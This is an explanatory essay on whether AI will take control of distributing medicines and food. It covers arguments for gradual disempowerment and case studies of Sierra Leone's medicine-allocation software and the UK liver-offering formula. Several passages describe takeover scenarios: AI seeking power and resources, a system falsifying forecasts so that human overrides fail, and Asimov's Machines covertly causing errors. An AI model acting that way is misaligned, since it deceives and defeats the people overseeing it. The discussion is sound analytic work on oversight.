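# Whether and when AI systems will take over management and the distribution of scarce goods such as medicines and food

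## The argument that small delegations add up to control

Health ministries, hospitals and food aid agencies use software to help decide who should receive scarce goods. Most of these systems are narrow, and a person approves the result. Some writers nonetheless expect the practice to end with machines in control of medicines, food and other essentials. They argue that each handover makes sense when people agree to it, but that together the handovers leave people unable to take back control.

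A hypothetical case illustrates most of the argument. A stock manager runs a district medical store that supplies forty clinics. The clinics have asked for 9,000 courses of malaria treatment next month, but the store has only 6,000. A program forecasts how many patients each clinic will see and proposes how to divide the supply. (Sierra Leone uses roughly similar software to help distribute medicines.) The manager reads the proposal, finds nothing odd in it and accepts it.

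She has just made an *allocation decision*, which sets who receives how much of a good when there is not enough for everyone. The program is a *decision support tool*. It proposes a split, and she is formally responsible for accepting or changing it. The split depends on the program's *objective*, the quantity its makers designed it to maximise or minimise. Here it minimises the number of patients the clinics turn away, so it sends tablets where patients are most likely to use them, which favours busy clinics with steady demand. If the makers had chosen to protect the worst-supplied clinic instead, small remote clinics would receive more.

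Suppose the manager knows that a bridge is down and that one clinic will soon be treating its neighbour's patients, so she adds 200 courses to that clinic's share. Her change is an *override*, and examining the list with the power to change it is *human review*. If the lorries leave ten minutes after the proposal arrives, or if her supervisor treats every change as misconduct, she keeps the legal right to decide but loses *effective control*, the practical ability to change or reverse decisions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list four things a reviewer needs: usable information, enough time to consider it, the authority to intervene, and a practical way to change the outcome. Without these, they argue, approval becomes largely formal. They are writing about civilisation-scale catastrophe, but the list also applies to a medical store.

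### Five levels of delegation

The *level of delegation* is how much the manager has handed over to the program, which is separate from how good the program is. It ranges from a forecast she is free to ignore to an arrangement nobody can end, and "taking over" means something different at each level.

| Level | Example | What "taking over" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The manager reads a demand forecast and writes her own order | Staff consult the software as a matter of routine |
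| Default | The order form arrives filled in and stands unless she changes it | Proposals go through almost unaltered |
| Decision without review | The software places the order and dispatches the lorries | Staff learn of decisions afterwards, if at all |
| Choice of the objective | The software settles whether the store should minimise patients turned away or deaths | The software determines whose need counts most |
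| Control that people cannot take back | The ministry may cancel the contract, but nobody left on its staff can plan a month's deliveries | The right to withdraw has no practical use |

The claims that machines already run the food supply and that people are firmly in charge may both be right, about different kinds of decisions. Some industries have long let machines make decisions without review. In an essay on "algocracy" (the academic A. Aneesh's word for rule by algorithm), the writer Calum Chace notes that algorithms initiate and execute many trades on stock and commodity exchanges, manage resources inside electricity, gas and water companies, and govern important parts of the supply chains that stock supermarkets. He expects people to be much less comfortable letting machines allocate new housing or set the cost ceiling for a powerful new drug. Setting a cost ceiling is close to setting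 an objective, because the ceiling determines how much a health service will pay for a given benefit and therefore which patients go without.

Moving from default to decision without review is a bigger change than it may seem. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that permission to act directly can alter the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and that it removes a chance to check beforehand. Nobody ever grants the arrangement in the last row of the table, but any of the others can turn into it. For example, a tool that only fills in forms may become impossible to remove if the people who used to fill them in are gone.

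### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting machine control can now be set out so that each part is open to checking against working systems.

1. On a stated measure, the system allocates better than staff do.
2. Overriding it therefore looks harmful, and staff override it less and less.
3. The staff and skills that an organisation needs in order to decide without the system shrink.
4. Officials apply the same reasoning to larger decisions, including the choice of the objective.
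5. People can no longer reverse the arrangement in practice.

The "stated measure" in step 1 covers only what somebody chose to count, and a manager may override a proposal for the sake of something that nobody counted. Even where the measure is fair, step 2 treats what is true on average as if it were true in each case. For example, a manager might override thirty proposals in a year. In ten of them she knows about something like the bridge, and each override saves 40 patients from being turned away. In the other twenty she follows a hunch, and each override leaves 30 patients without treatment. In total, her overrides have helped 400 patients and harmed 600. A supervisor who sees only the total will correctly conclude that her overrides do harm on average and will tell her to stop, which also prevents the overrides that help. It would be better to find out which overrides helped and which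 did harm, but a district store may not have the records or time to do this.

The usual statistic here is the *compliance rate*, which measures how closely the decisions staff carry out match those the system proposed. A high rate may mean that the proposals are good and the staff can tell, but it may also reflect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

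Step 3 needs no further decision. Planners retire, the ministry sees no reason to replace them, and new recruits learn to operate the program rather than to plan. In the wider theory of *gradual disempowerment*, this is one instance of humans losing influence over economies, states and culture because AI replaces them in many small steps.

Step 4 is the weakest step in the argument. A system can only allocate better according to some measure, so its record cannot show that it would be better at choosing the measure. For example, the record of a program that has reduced the number of patients turned away is not evidence on whether that number matters more than infant deaths. The two could be compared using a broader measure, such as years of healthy life, but someone would have to choose that measure too. Defenders of the argument can reply that people may lose control of the objective without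 anyone reasoning about it. A contractor might pick a convenient measure in the first year, and ten years later nobody might remember that there was a choice.

The argument also has a shorter form that leaves out step 4. An organisation that loses its planners may be unable to stop using a medicines program, even if the program never takes on a larger task. That would be a local problem, perhaps a serious one. The argument needs step 4 to conclude that machines would control the distribution of essentials in general, so evidence of lock-in at one agency should not count as evidence for the whole argument.

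### From Asimov to *Superintelligence Strategy*

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is an early version of the idea. According to a summary in Deseret News (2026), supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy by 2052 and have eliminated shortages, famine and unemployment. Each of the four regions has its own Machine. The official in charge of the East, where the Machine plans the food supply of 1.7 billion people, thinks his own job requires little work. His counterpart in the Tropics insists that people could manage without their Machine, though less well and more slowly. Nobody can audit the Machines, because each was developed over ten rounds in which one artificial brain helped design a more complicated successor.

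Then small errors appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience cannot work. When an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine gains data about his tendency to do so and adjusts its next answer just enough to cancel the deviation. On her account, managers keep the right to override the Machines, but overriding them has no effect, so the managers have legal control without effective control. She concludes that the Machines caused the errors deliberately, to weaken opponents whose success would harm humanity. Deseret News notes that Calvin calls the outcome wonderful and Byerley calls it horrible, and that Asimov ends the story there.

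Calvin tells those who mourn the loss of control that people never had it, because they were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces they did not understand. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, finds an unresolved tension in the story between this view and its anxiety about machine rule. Calvin's point partly holds for real stores. Nobody ever had full control of a store whose deliveries depend on the rains and on a foreign manufacturer, so a fair test of step 5 compares what people can change now with what they could change before the software came.

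Theodore Kaczynski, whose mail bombs killed three people in the United States, made the argument in nonfiction in his 1995 manifesto *Industrial Society and Its Future*. He described a society that drifts into dependence on machines because their decisions bring better results, until switching them off would be ruinous, without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the passage widely known in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He condemned the crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski's mechanism differs from step 3 in that he expected the decisions themselves to become too complex for people, a problem that training does little to solve, although it can restore lost skills.

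*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" means existential risk), published by the research group AI Impacts in 2024, sets out the argument in numbered premises. It holds that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so most decisions will probably go to them. They will also often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because superior judgement lets them manipulate situations. If they make most decisions, humans lose control of the future, and a future outside human control will be bad by human values. The page adds that AI systems could be superior in quality of thought, cost or speed. This makes step 1 much easier to satisfy, since a short-staffed agency might adopt a program that allocates no better than its planners because it costs less. AI Impacts has no premise about vanishing skills, but it does assume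 that losing control would be bad. The five steps above don't rely on that value judgement, and people could lose control of a distribution system that continues to serve them well.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the fullest recent account of this drift. Under the heading "Erosion of Control", it describes AI systems that begin by writing emails and handling administrative tasks, go on to supervise departments, and end up managing supply chains too large for any person. In its forecast, firms that don't rely on AI for decisions fall behind those that do, people lose the skills to take back control, and shutting the systems down becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. The paper attributes this to "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saved time or money. The mechanism is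 plausible, but the passage offers no measurements of lost skills or of how disruptive a shutdown would be. Such measurements could come from steps 2 and 3.

### Drift and seizure

Most discussion of AI takeover concerns AI systems that actively seize power, rather than small delegations that add up to control. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" for such seizures. He sets aside a different route to disempowerment, in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. In the argument he outlines for seizure, AI systems that choose actions to promote a goal may try to acquire a great deal of money and other all-purpose resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility deserves study.

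Deliberate takeover and drift would look quite different in the medical store. A system trying to keep its position might falsify a forecast so that the manager's overrides turned out badly. Under drift, the program keeps doing exactly what its objective requires, and control is lost through changes among the staff. Asimov's story moves from drift to deliberate takeover, as the world comes to rely on the Machines by consent and the Machines then act covertly to protect their place. AI Impacts' premise about decisions that nobody allocated makes the same move. The five-step argument involves only drift, so it needs no assumption about what an AI system wants.

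Hendrycks and colleagues classify loss of control by cause. It can be structural, when society gradually yields decisions to systems that become indispensable; intentional, when somebody releases a harmful system; or accidental, when automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards. Research on controlling AI has concentrated on the behaviour of very capable machines. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gathers dozens of published definitions of the control problem, many of which concern keeping a superintelligent system's aims in line with human wishes. One definition instead refers to the human ability to "retain or regain control" of a situation. The word "regain" matters for gradual loss of control because the owners of a perfectly obedient system can still be unable to give it up.

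Bales also separates three meanings of "disempowerment" that are useful beyond his own topic. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, including their power to get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Efficient machine allocation could reduce incapacitation, because more people would get their medicine, while increasing disenfranchisement. People who disagree about whether AI distribution is a threat often have different kinds of disempowerment in mind.

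### The case that delegation leaves people in charge

The opposing position is that people delegate constantly and keep the power to change the goals, the rules and the delegates. Patients delegate to surgeons and shareholders to managers. The stock manager cannot make a malaria tablet or rebuild a lorry's engine, but nobody thinks the factory or the garage governs her. AI Impacts gives a version of this argument as the key counterargument to its own case. It says that owning software far superior to them does not generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. Having power over others does not always disempower them either. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the team's good.

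Someone who takes this view can accept steps 1 to 3 in full. The program may allocate better, overrides may become rarer and the old planners may retire. But they reject step 5, the claim that people cannot reverse the arrangement. They also reject the part of step 4 in which people hand over the objective, since a ministry that lets software plan its deliveries still decides what the deliveries are for.

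Sienicki and Sienicki take the possibility of permanent disempowerment seriously, but they partly agree with the objectors. They argue that delegation, dependence and even a temporary interruption of control do not amount to disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Their concern begins when people permanently lose those means of revision. They also do not think that people must supervise every action or understand every component to have meaningful agency.

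They also describe how people could lose the practical means of revising a delegation without any change in the law. An organisation may have legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Applied to the medical store, their six factors in the capacity to intervene are whether anyone can trace a shortage to the program, whether staff can see what it is doing, whether somebody has real authority to stop it, whether they can do so without stopping everything connected to it, how many clinics depend on it, and whether another way of planning deliveries would keep working if it failed. They give no formula for combining these factors and don't treat any of this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make it easier to stop a system.

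The two sides disagree most directly about what counts as replacing a delegate. When a ministry hires a haulage company, the knowledge of how to run deliveries moves to other people, and the ministry can hire them or their rivals later. When it hands planning to software, eventually no person may have that knowledge. The objector can answer that the ministry could still buy a competing program. For many purposes that is enough control, because a program that allocates badly would lose the contract. But the ministry would still be choosing among machines, and it would need someone who could judge which of them allocated better and by what measure. That skill is smaller than planning forty clinics' deliveries by hand, and much easier to maintain.

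Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Similarly, a ministry that has run one program for ten years may have had no reason to drop it, so long use is weak evidence for step 5. Stopping the software for a planned month and counting the clinics that still received their medicines would provide far stronger evidence for or against it.

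## How software distributes medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's Free Health Care Initiative, launched in 2010, provides free medicines to pregnant women and children under five. Since 2023, software has proposed how much of each product the country's public clinics should receive. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, by Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, describes the system and its first trial. *Nature* published the final version in 2026. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and officials of the National Medical Supplies Agency and the health ministry wrote the paper, so the people who built and ran the system also evaluated it. The trial bears directly on the first two steps of the argument, that software allocates better than staff and that staff then stop overriding it.

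### The earlier practice

The agency sends out medicines once a quarter, so a clinic that runs out early may wait weeks for more. *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Chung, 2024; LMICs are low- and middle-income countries) describes how the agency divided its stock before the new system arrived. Districts sent in requests, usually based on average use over the previous three months. The agency typically sent 70% of each product to the district stores that supply clinics, 15% to district hospitals and 15% to hospitals in the Western Area, around the capital. It divided the clinics' 70% among the districts, so a district given a tenth of that portion received 7% of the national stock. District staff then divided that amount among their clinics.

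An Excel tool from Crown Agents, a non-profit development organisation, did most of the arithmetic for distributing medicines. District managers changed its figures heavily because they thought it misjudged what their clinics needed. Its inputs were poor. Bastani and colleagues report that about 40% of the monthly records of medicine use were missing, and staff sometimes had to work from the previous quarter's requests.

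In the first quarter of 2022, 42% of the needs across the country's facilities went unmet, partly because of how the agency and the districts divided the stock. In Tonkolili district that quarter, 10% of the facilities that had run out before were still short, while 22% of those with stock held more than they could use. Much of the surplus expired before the next delivery.

### From clinic records to forecasts

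Each quarter, the new system first extracts records of what every facility received, dispensed and had left. It discards records that don't add up and records from months when a clinic ran out of a medicine. A clinic that received 30 courses of treatment and dispensed them all may have had 50 patients asking for them, so a forecast based on 30 would leave it short again.

The remaining records are used to train a *random forest*, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about factors such as a clinic's recent use, its location and the month. The forest predicts average demand for each product at each clinic, and the clinic's history shows how much demand tends to vary around that average. Together, these give a range of possible demand levels with a probability for each.

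On average, the researchers had only 28 reliable records for each combination of clinic and product, too few to forecast each one separately. So they pooled the data, an approach called *multi-task learning*, and trained one model on all medicines at all clinics and another on supplies and equipment. A seasonal rise that is clear at well-documented clinics can then inform the forecast for a clinic whose records have gaps.

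Pooling has a drawback. Records are thinnest where clinics lack staff, often in the poorest areas, and these places may not behave like the rest. To correct for this, the researchers made a cruder forecast that needs no clinic records. They used population maps, travel times and satellite images of vegetation, which can indicate human activity, to estimate how many people each clinic serves. They multiplied that number by the local share of women and children and by average use per person. The system adds artificial records based on this cruder forecast to the training data, which pulls the main forecast towards the cruder one where real records are scarce. Statisticians call this a *catalytic prior*.

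The last refinement makes forecasts more accurate where they affect the outcome. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same project, points out that a clinic with full shelves needs no delivery, so a precise forecast of its demand is of little use. The system therefore first trains an ordinary model, plans an allocation with it and identifies which clinics would run short. It then retrains the model with extra weight on those clinics' records. The extra weight doesn't make a patient at those clinics count for more when the system divides the stock.

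Before deployment, the team tested the method on historical data held out of training, assuming unusually low stocks. On average, the new system left 98% less demand unmet than the Excel tool. It left 27% less unmet than dividing the stock in proportion to the number of women and children in each area, and the extra weighting accounted for a 5% improvement. If the Excel tool had turned away 100 patients, the new system would have turned away 2 and the simple head count about 3. This conversion is rough because the percentages are averages across products, but it suggests that the Excel tool was easy to improve on and that a ministry could get most of the benefit without machine learning.

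The test also compared the software with a spreadsheet alone, but in practice managers corrected the spreadsheet's amounts before clinics received their supplies. Only a field trial could show whether the software did better than the spreadsheet and the managers together.

### Dividing the stock

Once it has the forecasts, the system chooses the deliveries that minimise expected unmet demand, meaning the average number of patients whom clinics would turn away, without sending out more than the agency has. It does this for each product separately. In symbols, it chooses the amounts a₁, a₂, …, a_N for the N clinics so as to

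minimise E[ Σₙ max(Dₙ − sₙ − aₙ, 0) ], subject to Σₙ aₙ ≤ B and every aₙ ≥ 0.

Here Dₙ is the uncertain demand at clinic n, sₙ is the stock on its shelves, aₙ is the delivery and B is the total available. The "max" sets the shortage to zero when a clinic has more than it needs, so a surplus at one clinic can't offset a shortage at another. E is the average over possible demands, which the computer estimates by drawing many sets of demands from the forecasts. It then finds the deliveries that give the lowest average shortage across those sets.

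The range of demand matters as well as the average, as an example with two clinics shows. The agency has 100 units, and both clinics have empty shelves. Clinic A is equally likely to need 40 or 80 units, and clinic B will need exactly 50. Average demand is therefore 60 at A and 50 at B, so dividing the units in proportion to average demand gives A about 54.5 and B about 45.5.

| Split | Unmet if A needs 40 | Unmet if A needs 80 | Expected unmet demand |
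|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to A, 50 to B | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 54.5 to A, 45.5 to B | 4.5 | 30 | about 17 |

If A needs 80, the clinics need 130 units in total, and 30 patients go without under either split. If A needs 40, there is enough for everyone, but the proportional split leaves spare units at A while B turns patients away. The equal split avoids that waste, and no other split does better, because the fiftieth unit at B is certain to reach a patient, while any unit beyond the fortieth at A has only an even chance of doing so.

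Under the better plan, clinic B's patients always get their medicine, but half the time 30 of clinic A's 80 patients do not. The objective includes only the total shortage, so how the shortage is divided between the clinics doesn't affect a plan's score. If both clinics were certain to need 80, a split of 50 and 50 would score the same as a split of 80 and 20, because each would leave 60 patients without medicine.

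According to Bastani and colleagues, the agency's earlier rules held back a reserve and set a minimum and a maximum for each facility. The formula in the preprint includes no such limits, so protecting a particular clinic would require an added rule or a manager's override.

Chung and colleagues chose not to minimise the number of facilities that run out, because the best way to do that may be to send nothing to a few busy ones. For example, suppose a hospital is certain to need 100 units, ten small clinics each need either 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the agency has 200 units. If the agency gives each clinic 20 units and the hospital none, only the hospital runs out, but it turns away 100 patients while about 50 units sit unused in the clinics. If the agency gives the hospital 100 units and each clinic 10, about five clinics run out, but only about 50 patients go without.

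### The 2023 trial

In 2023 the government introduced the system in 5 districts that it chose at random from the country's 16. These districts had 312 facilities, and the 746 in the other 11 served as controls. Nobody records every patient who leaves without medicine, so the researchers measured consumption, the amount that clinics dispensed. If the number of patients who need a medicine stays the same, each extra patient served is one fewer turned away.

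Consumption in the trial districts was an estimated 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. This estimate comes from a method called *synthetic difference-in-differences*. Ordinary difference-in-differences compares changes. If consumption rises by 10 in the trial districts and by 4 elsewhere, the estimated effect is 6. The synthetic version also weights the control facilities and the earlier quarters so that consumption in the control and trial groups follows parallel paths before the trial.

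The preprint reports a larger gain, 44%, at facilities that had run out at least once before. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, gives 32% in its account of the *Nature* paper. The overall figure stayed at 19%, but the estimated number of women and children the system covers fell from 3.7 million in the preprint to 2 million in the abstract published with the data, *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026). The number of stockouts fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, which is unsurprising because the system was not designed to minimise stockouts. It costs $30 a month in server fees to run and requires no extra staff.

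The 19% increase may not mean 19% more tablets, because the researchers calculated it from converted figures. According to the preprint's supplement, they subtracted each product's average consumption and divided by its usual spread, so zero on the resulting scale stands for average consumption rather than none. Suppose facilities dispense 100 tablets on average, with a spread of 60. A clinic that goes from 130 tablets to 136 moves from 0.5 to 0.6 on the scale, a rise of 20%, although it has dispensed less than 5% more tablets. The result is therefore better evidence that consumption rose than of how many more patients received medicine.

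Chance could also have affected the results, because the trial had more than a thousand facilities but only 16 districts, and a late convoy or a disease outbreak can affect a whole district at once. The government had also fixed the control districts' supplies beforehand and gave the trial districts what remained. The researchers argue that the new system therefore did not influence how much stock the trial districts received, but an unusually large remainder would have raised consumption there however staff divided it.

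In the system's favour, the two groups did not differ significantly before the trial. A separate comparison with 25 products that the system did not allocate also showed a large gain, reported as 48% in the preprint's main text but 40% in its supplement. Together, the results make it likely that the system did better than the spreadsheet and the managers' corrections combined, though the margin is uncertain. This supports step 1 of the argument, on the measure the government chose.

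### Who decided

The system also changed the managers' role. Previously, district staff received a bulk supply and worked out each clinic's share with the help of the spreadsheet. The new system calculates an amount for every clinic directly from the central stock, and managers at the agency and in the districts review the list before it becomes final. This moved the districts from close to the advice level of delegation to the default level.

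Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that local officials can always override the recommendations. In the trial they seldom did. The researchers compared the recommendations with pharmacists' documents and delivery invoices, and found compliance of 100% in Tonkolili, 97% in Falaba, 96% in Karene, 93% in Kono and 89% in Pujehun. They attributed the lower figures in Kono and Pujehun to problems with logistics and communication. If they are right, the few departures from the recommendations may have had little to do with officials' judgement. After the government extended the system to the whole country later in 2023, every district reported full compliance.

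Chung and colleagues also estimate that consumption rose by 36% in the three districts with the highest compliance. To calculate this, they treated Kono and Pujehun as if they had never received the system and credited the whole gain to the other three districts, even though those two districts carried out roughly nine-tenths of what the system proposed. The estimate therefore can't prove to a supervisor that changing the proposals harms patients, which is the reasoning in step 2.

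The managers may have accepted every proposal because the proposals were sound. They had changed figures they distrusted before, and they had used the spreadsheet long enough to know its faults. The new tool presented its results in the same format and came with training, so they were well placed to compare the two. If the new figures matched what they knew of their clinics, they had little reason to change them.

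Full compliance could also mean that review had become a formality. In its early form the system covered 45 products at 1,058 facilities, or up to about 47,000 separate quantities a quarter. At least one manager in the country probably knew of a closed road or a departed nurse that justified changing one of them. The figure after the national rollout also relies on what districts reported, whereas the researchers checked the trial figures against invoices. High compliance was one of the government's reasons for adopting the system, so districts may have felt they were expected to report full compliance.

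The figures may also leave out some human review. If managers asked for corrections before the list became final, and the agency made them, deliveries would match the final list perfectly even though people had changed the list.

Better records could help show whether managers accept the system's proposals because they agree with them or because they defer to the software. The agency would need to keep the system's original proposal, every later change, the reason for it and the time each manager spent on the list. For a random sample of clinics, managers could also write down their own amounts before seeing the system's. High compliance would be no cause for concern if the two sets of figures were close. If the figures were far apart and the managers still accepted every proposal, the managers would be deferring to the software, and later consumption would show whether they were right to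 do so. A more direct test, similar to those experimenters have used with other decision aids, is to plant a few obvious errors, such as a busy clinic with a tenth of its usual supply, and count how many the managers catch before the lorries leave.

People still made the larger choices. Policymakers proposed unmet demand as the objective. The researchers had wondered whether to favour rural clinics or to keep larger facilities from running out. In *Behind the Paper*, a member of the team recalls that field visits helped to answer this, because small clinics were often unreliable or closed and patients travelled to larger ones when their need was critical. That is a judgement about whose shortage matters more, and people made it after talking to staff and watching where patients went. (Similar choices are far more contentious when the scarce good is a donor liver.)

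Officials also helped to choose the products. In *Using Machine Learning to Distribute Aid in Sierra Leone with Angel Chung*, an Analytics at Wharton interview from early in the deployment, Chung described vaccines and malaria products as a possible extension. Penn Today later reported that the system covers more than 70 products, including tetanus vaccines and antimalarial medicines. The software therefore handles more products than before, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it has begun to choose its own objective, as step 4 would require.

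The system also does not control the total supply. International donors provide 70–80% of the country's essential medicines, and the amounts vary greatly from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2023, the government had too little stock and made no allocation.

The government could give up the system and go back to a spreadsheet or a simple head count without redesigning the rest of the agency's work, because the web application takes in and produces files in the same format as the old Excel tool. The government owns the application, whereas the agency had relied on a non-profit to maintain the Excel tool and help make the allocation decisions. Changing the system's objective would be harder, because the agency would need someone who could rewrite the optimisation and check the results.

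## Choosing what to maximise: donor livers in the United Kingdom

Sierra Leone's software can spread a shortage over hundreds of clinics, but a donor liver usually goes to one patient. On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the United Kingdom's liver waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation there. About 70% of people who join the list for a planned transplant receive one within two years. Since 2018, a formula has ranked most adults on the list for livers from one main group of donors. Its designers had to decide what a good allocation would achieve, and some of their most important decisions looked like technical details.

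### From zones to named patients

Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that, before 2018, each transplant centre was offered livers from donors in its own zone, and the order of patients within a centre depended on how badly they were thought to need a transplant. A very ill patient could therefore miss a suitable liver because the donor had died in another centre's zone.

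The National Liver Offering Scheme, which began on 20 March 2018, created a single national list for most livers from donors who die of a brain injury. Livers from donors who die after their hearts stop remain outside the scheme. They are about twice as likely to fail after the transplant. The local centre is offered these livers first, and its doctors choose the recipient.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the order of offers when an adult donor dies of a brain injury. Patients who will probably die within days come first. They are followed by small priority groups, such as patients with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer) and people who need a heart or lung as well as a liver. If surgeons can split the liver, centres treating children or very small adults may claim the left part. The program moves on to adults waiting for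 a planned transplant only after these steps.

At that point it picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the main list, which is for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. Otherwise it picks the list for "variant syndromes", other conditions that justify a transplant, such as itching so severe that the patient cannot sleep. The variant list is ordered by waiting time. The 90:10 split follows the proportion of new patients who have variant syndromes, so nobody has to weigh symptoms such as severe itching against a risk of death.

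On the main list, the program excludes patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies blood-group rules, and ranks everyone else by their *Transplant Benefit Score*. The top patient's centre receives an offer for that patient by name and has 45 minutes to answer. If the centre declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

### A score made from two predictions

The score is the difference between two predictions. One is how long a patient will survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other is how long the same patient will survive after receiving the particular liver on offer. Each prediction comes from a statistical model that NHS Blood and Transplant built from records of past patients.

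Each model produces a survival curve, which gives the patient's chance of still being alive at any later time. The area under the curve over five years is the average time that such a patient would live during those five years. If W(t) is the chance of being alive at time t without a transplant and T(t) is the chance with one, then

score = ∫₀⁵ T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ W(t) dt.

For example, a patient expected to live 4.4 of the next five years with the liver and 1.0 without it gains 3.4 years, or about 1,240 days.

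The models use 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, blood tests of liver and kidney function, and whether the patient needs dialysis or similar support. For patients with liver cancer, they also include the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and whether the donor had diabetes. Each patient's score therefore changes from one donor to the next.

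This is a statistical formula rather than a learning agent. It does not plan, and the weight it gives each fact stays the same until people replace it, whatever offers result. Identical inputs always give identical scores. Any moral judgement in the ranking therefore comes from the people who designed the formula or from the records they used.

### Need, utility and benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant considered three goals for ranking patients, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. Ranking by *need* puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by *utility* favours those who will live longest with the liver, and ranking by *benefit* favours those whose lives it will extend the most. Each goal can select a different person, as three invented patients show.

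| Invented patient | Expected years out of the next five, without a transplant | Expected years out of the next five, with a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Brian | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Carol | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Ranking by need would give the liver to Anna, ranking by utility to Brian, and ranking by benefit to Carol. The trust notes that most national schemes rank by need, which is easy to understand and fairly easy for doctors to predict, but the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant. Ranking by utility gets more years of life from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die waiting, and doctors find it hard to predict survival after a transplant. Ranking by benefit is a compromise that depends on both predictions.

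In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant set up a temporary working group and told it to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

Allen and colleagues describe the simulation behind the choice. They took patients whose records had not been used to build the models and worked out who would have received each liver under three rules: the waiting-list model alone, the post-transplant model alone, and the score combining both. They then compared deaths on the list and years of life under each rule with what had happened, and judged the combined score the best.

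The simulation tested the rules only on deaths and survival, the measures in the working group's instructions. If the instructions had also included the years that patients spend too ill to work, another rule might have performed best.

### Five years or a lifetime

The score counts only the first five years, a limit that can decide which of two patients receives a liver. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began.

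Suppose that two patients, both invented, match the same liver. One is 62 and the other is 25.

| Invented patient | Period counted | Expected years without a transplant | Expected years with a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 62 | Next five years | 1.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Aged 25 | Next five years | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Aged 62 | Whole life | 1.0 | 15 | 14 |
| Aged 25 | Whole life | 4 | 35 | 31 |

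The 62-year-old comes first under the five-year limit, gaining 3.3 years to the 25-year-old's 2.1, but the 25-year-old comes first when gains are counted over a whole life, by 31 years to 14. Both can expect to live through most of the five years after a transplant, so the limit excludes nearly all the extra time that the younger patient would gain later. The ranking under the limit therefore depends mainly on how soon each would die without the liver.

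Counting whole lives would involve a value judgement too. It would push older patients down the list even when they were close to death, and it would rely on predictions decades ahead. Another argument for treating the 62-year-old first doesn't depend on the five-year limit. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant, but the 25-year-old may well live long enough to receive a later liver. If one arrives within a year or so, both patients could survive. The argument fails if new older patients keep joining the list above the 25-year-old, because she might then get a liver only when she is dangerously ill, or never.

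### The dispute over age

The real formula favours older patients. Researchers applied it to patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between December 2002 and November 2023, and added synthetic data to represent a wider range of cases. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, even though both groups had a median of 56 on the UK end-stage liver disease score (UKELD), the usual British measure of how ill these patients are.

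Nearly all of the difference in scores between older and younger patients came from the waiting-list model, which predicts survival without a transplant. The models predicted almost the same survival after a transplant for both groups, with medians of 1,599 days for older patients and 1,573 for younger ones. Without a transplant, they predicted 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones.

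This could mean that the model is right. A 65-year-old may die sooner than a 30-year-old with the same blood results, and a scheme meant to prevent deaths should then treat the older patient as more urgent. But the model could also be wrong, because patients leave the waiting list when they receive a liver, and its records don't show how long they would have lived without one. If doctors used to give the sickest young patients transplants quickly, the records would contain few deaths among them, and the model could overestimate how long such patients can wait.

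These possibilities call for different remedies. Better estimates would correct a mistaken prediction about young patients on the list, but the score would still count only the first five years. Counting more years would give younger patients credit for their longer lives, but it would not correct an error in the waiting-list model.

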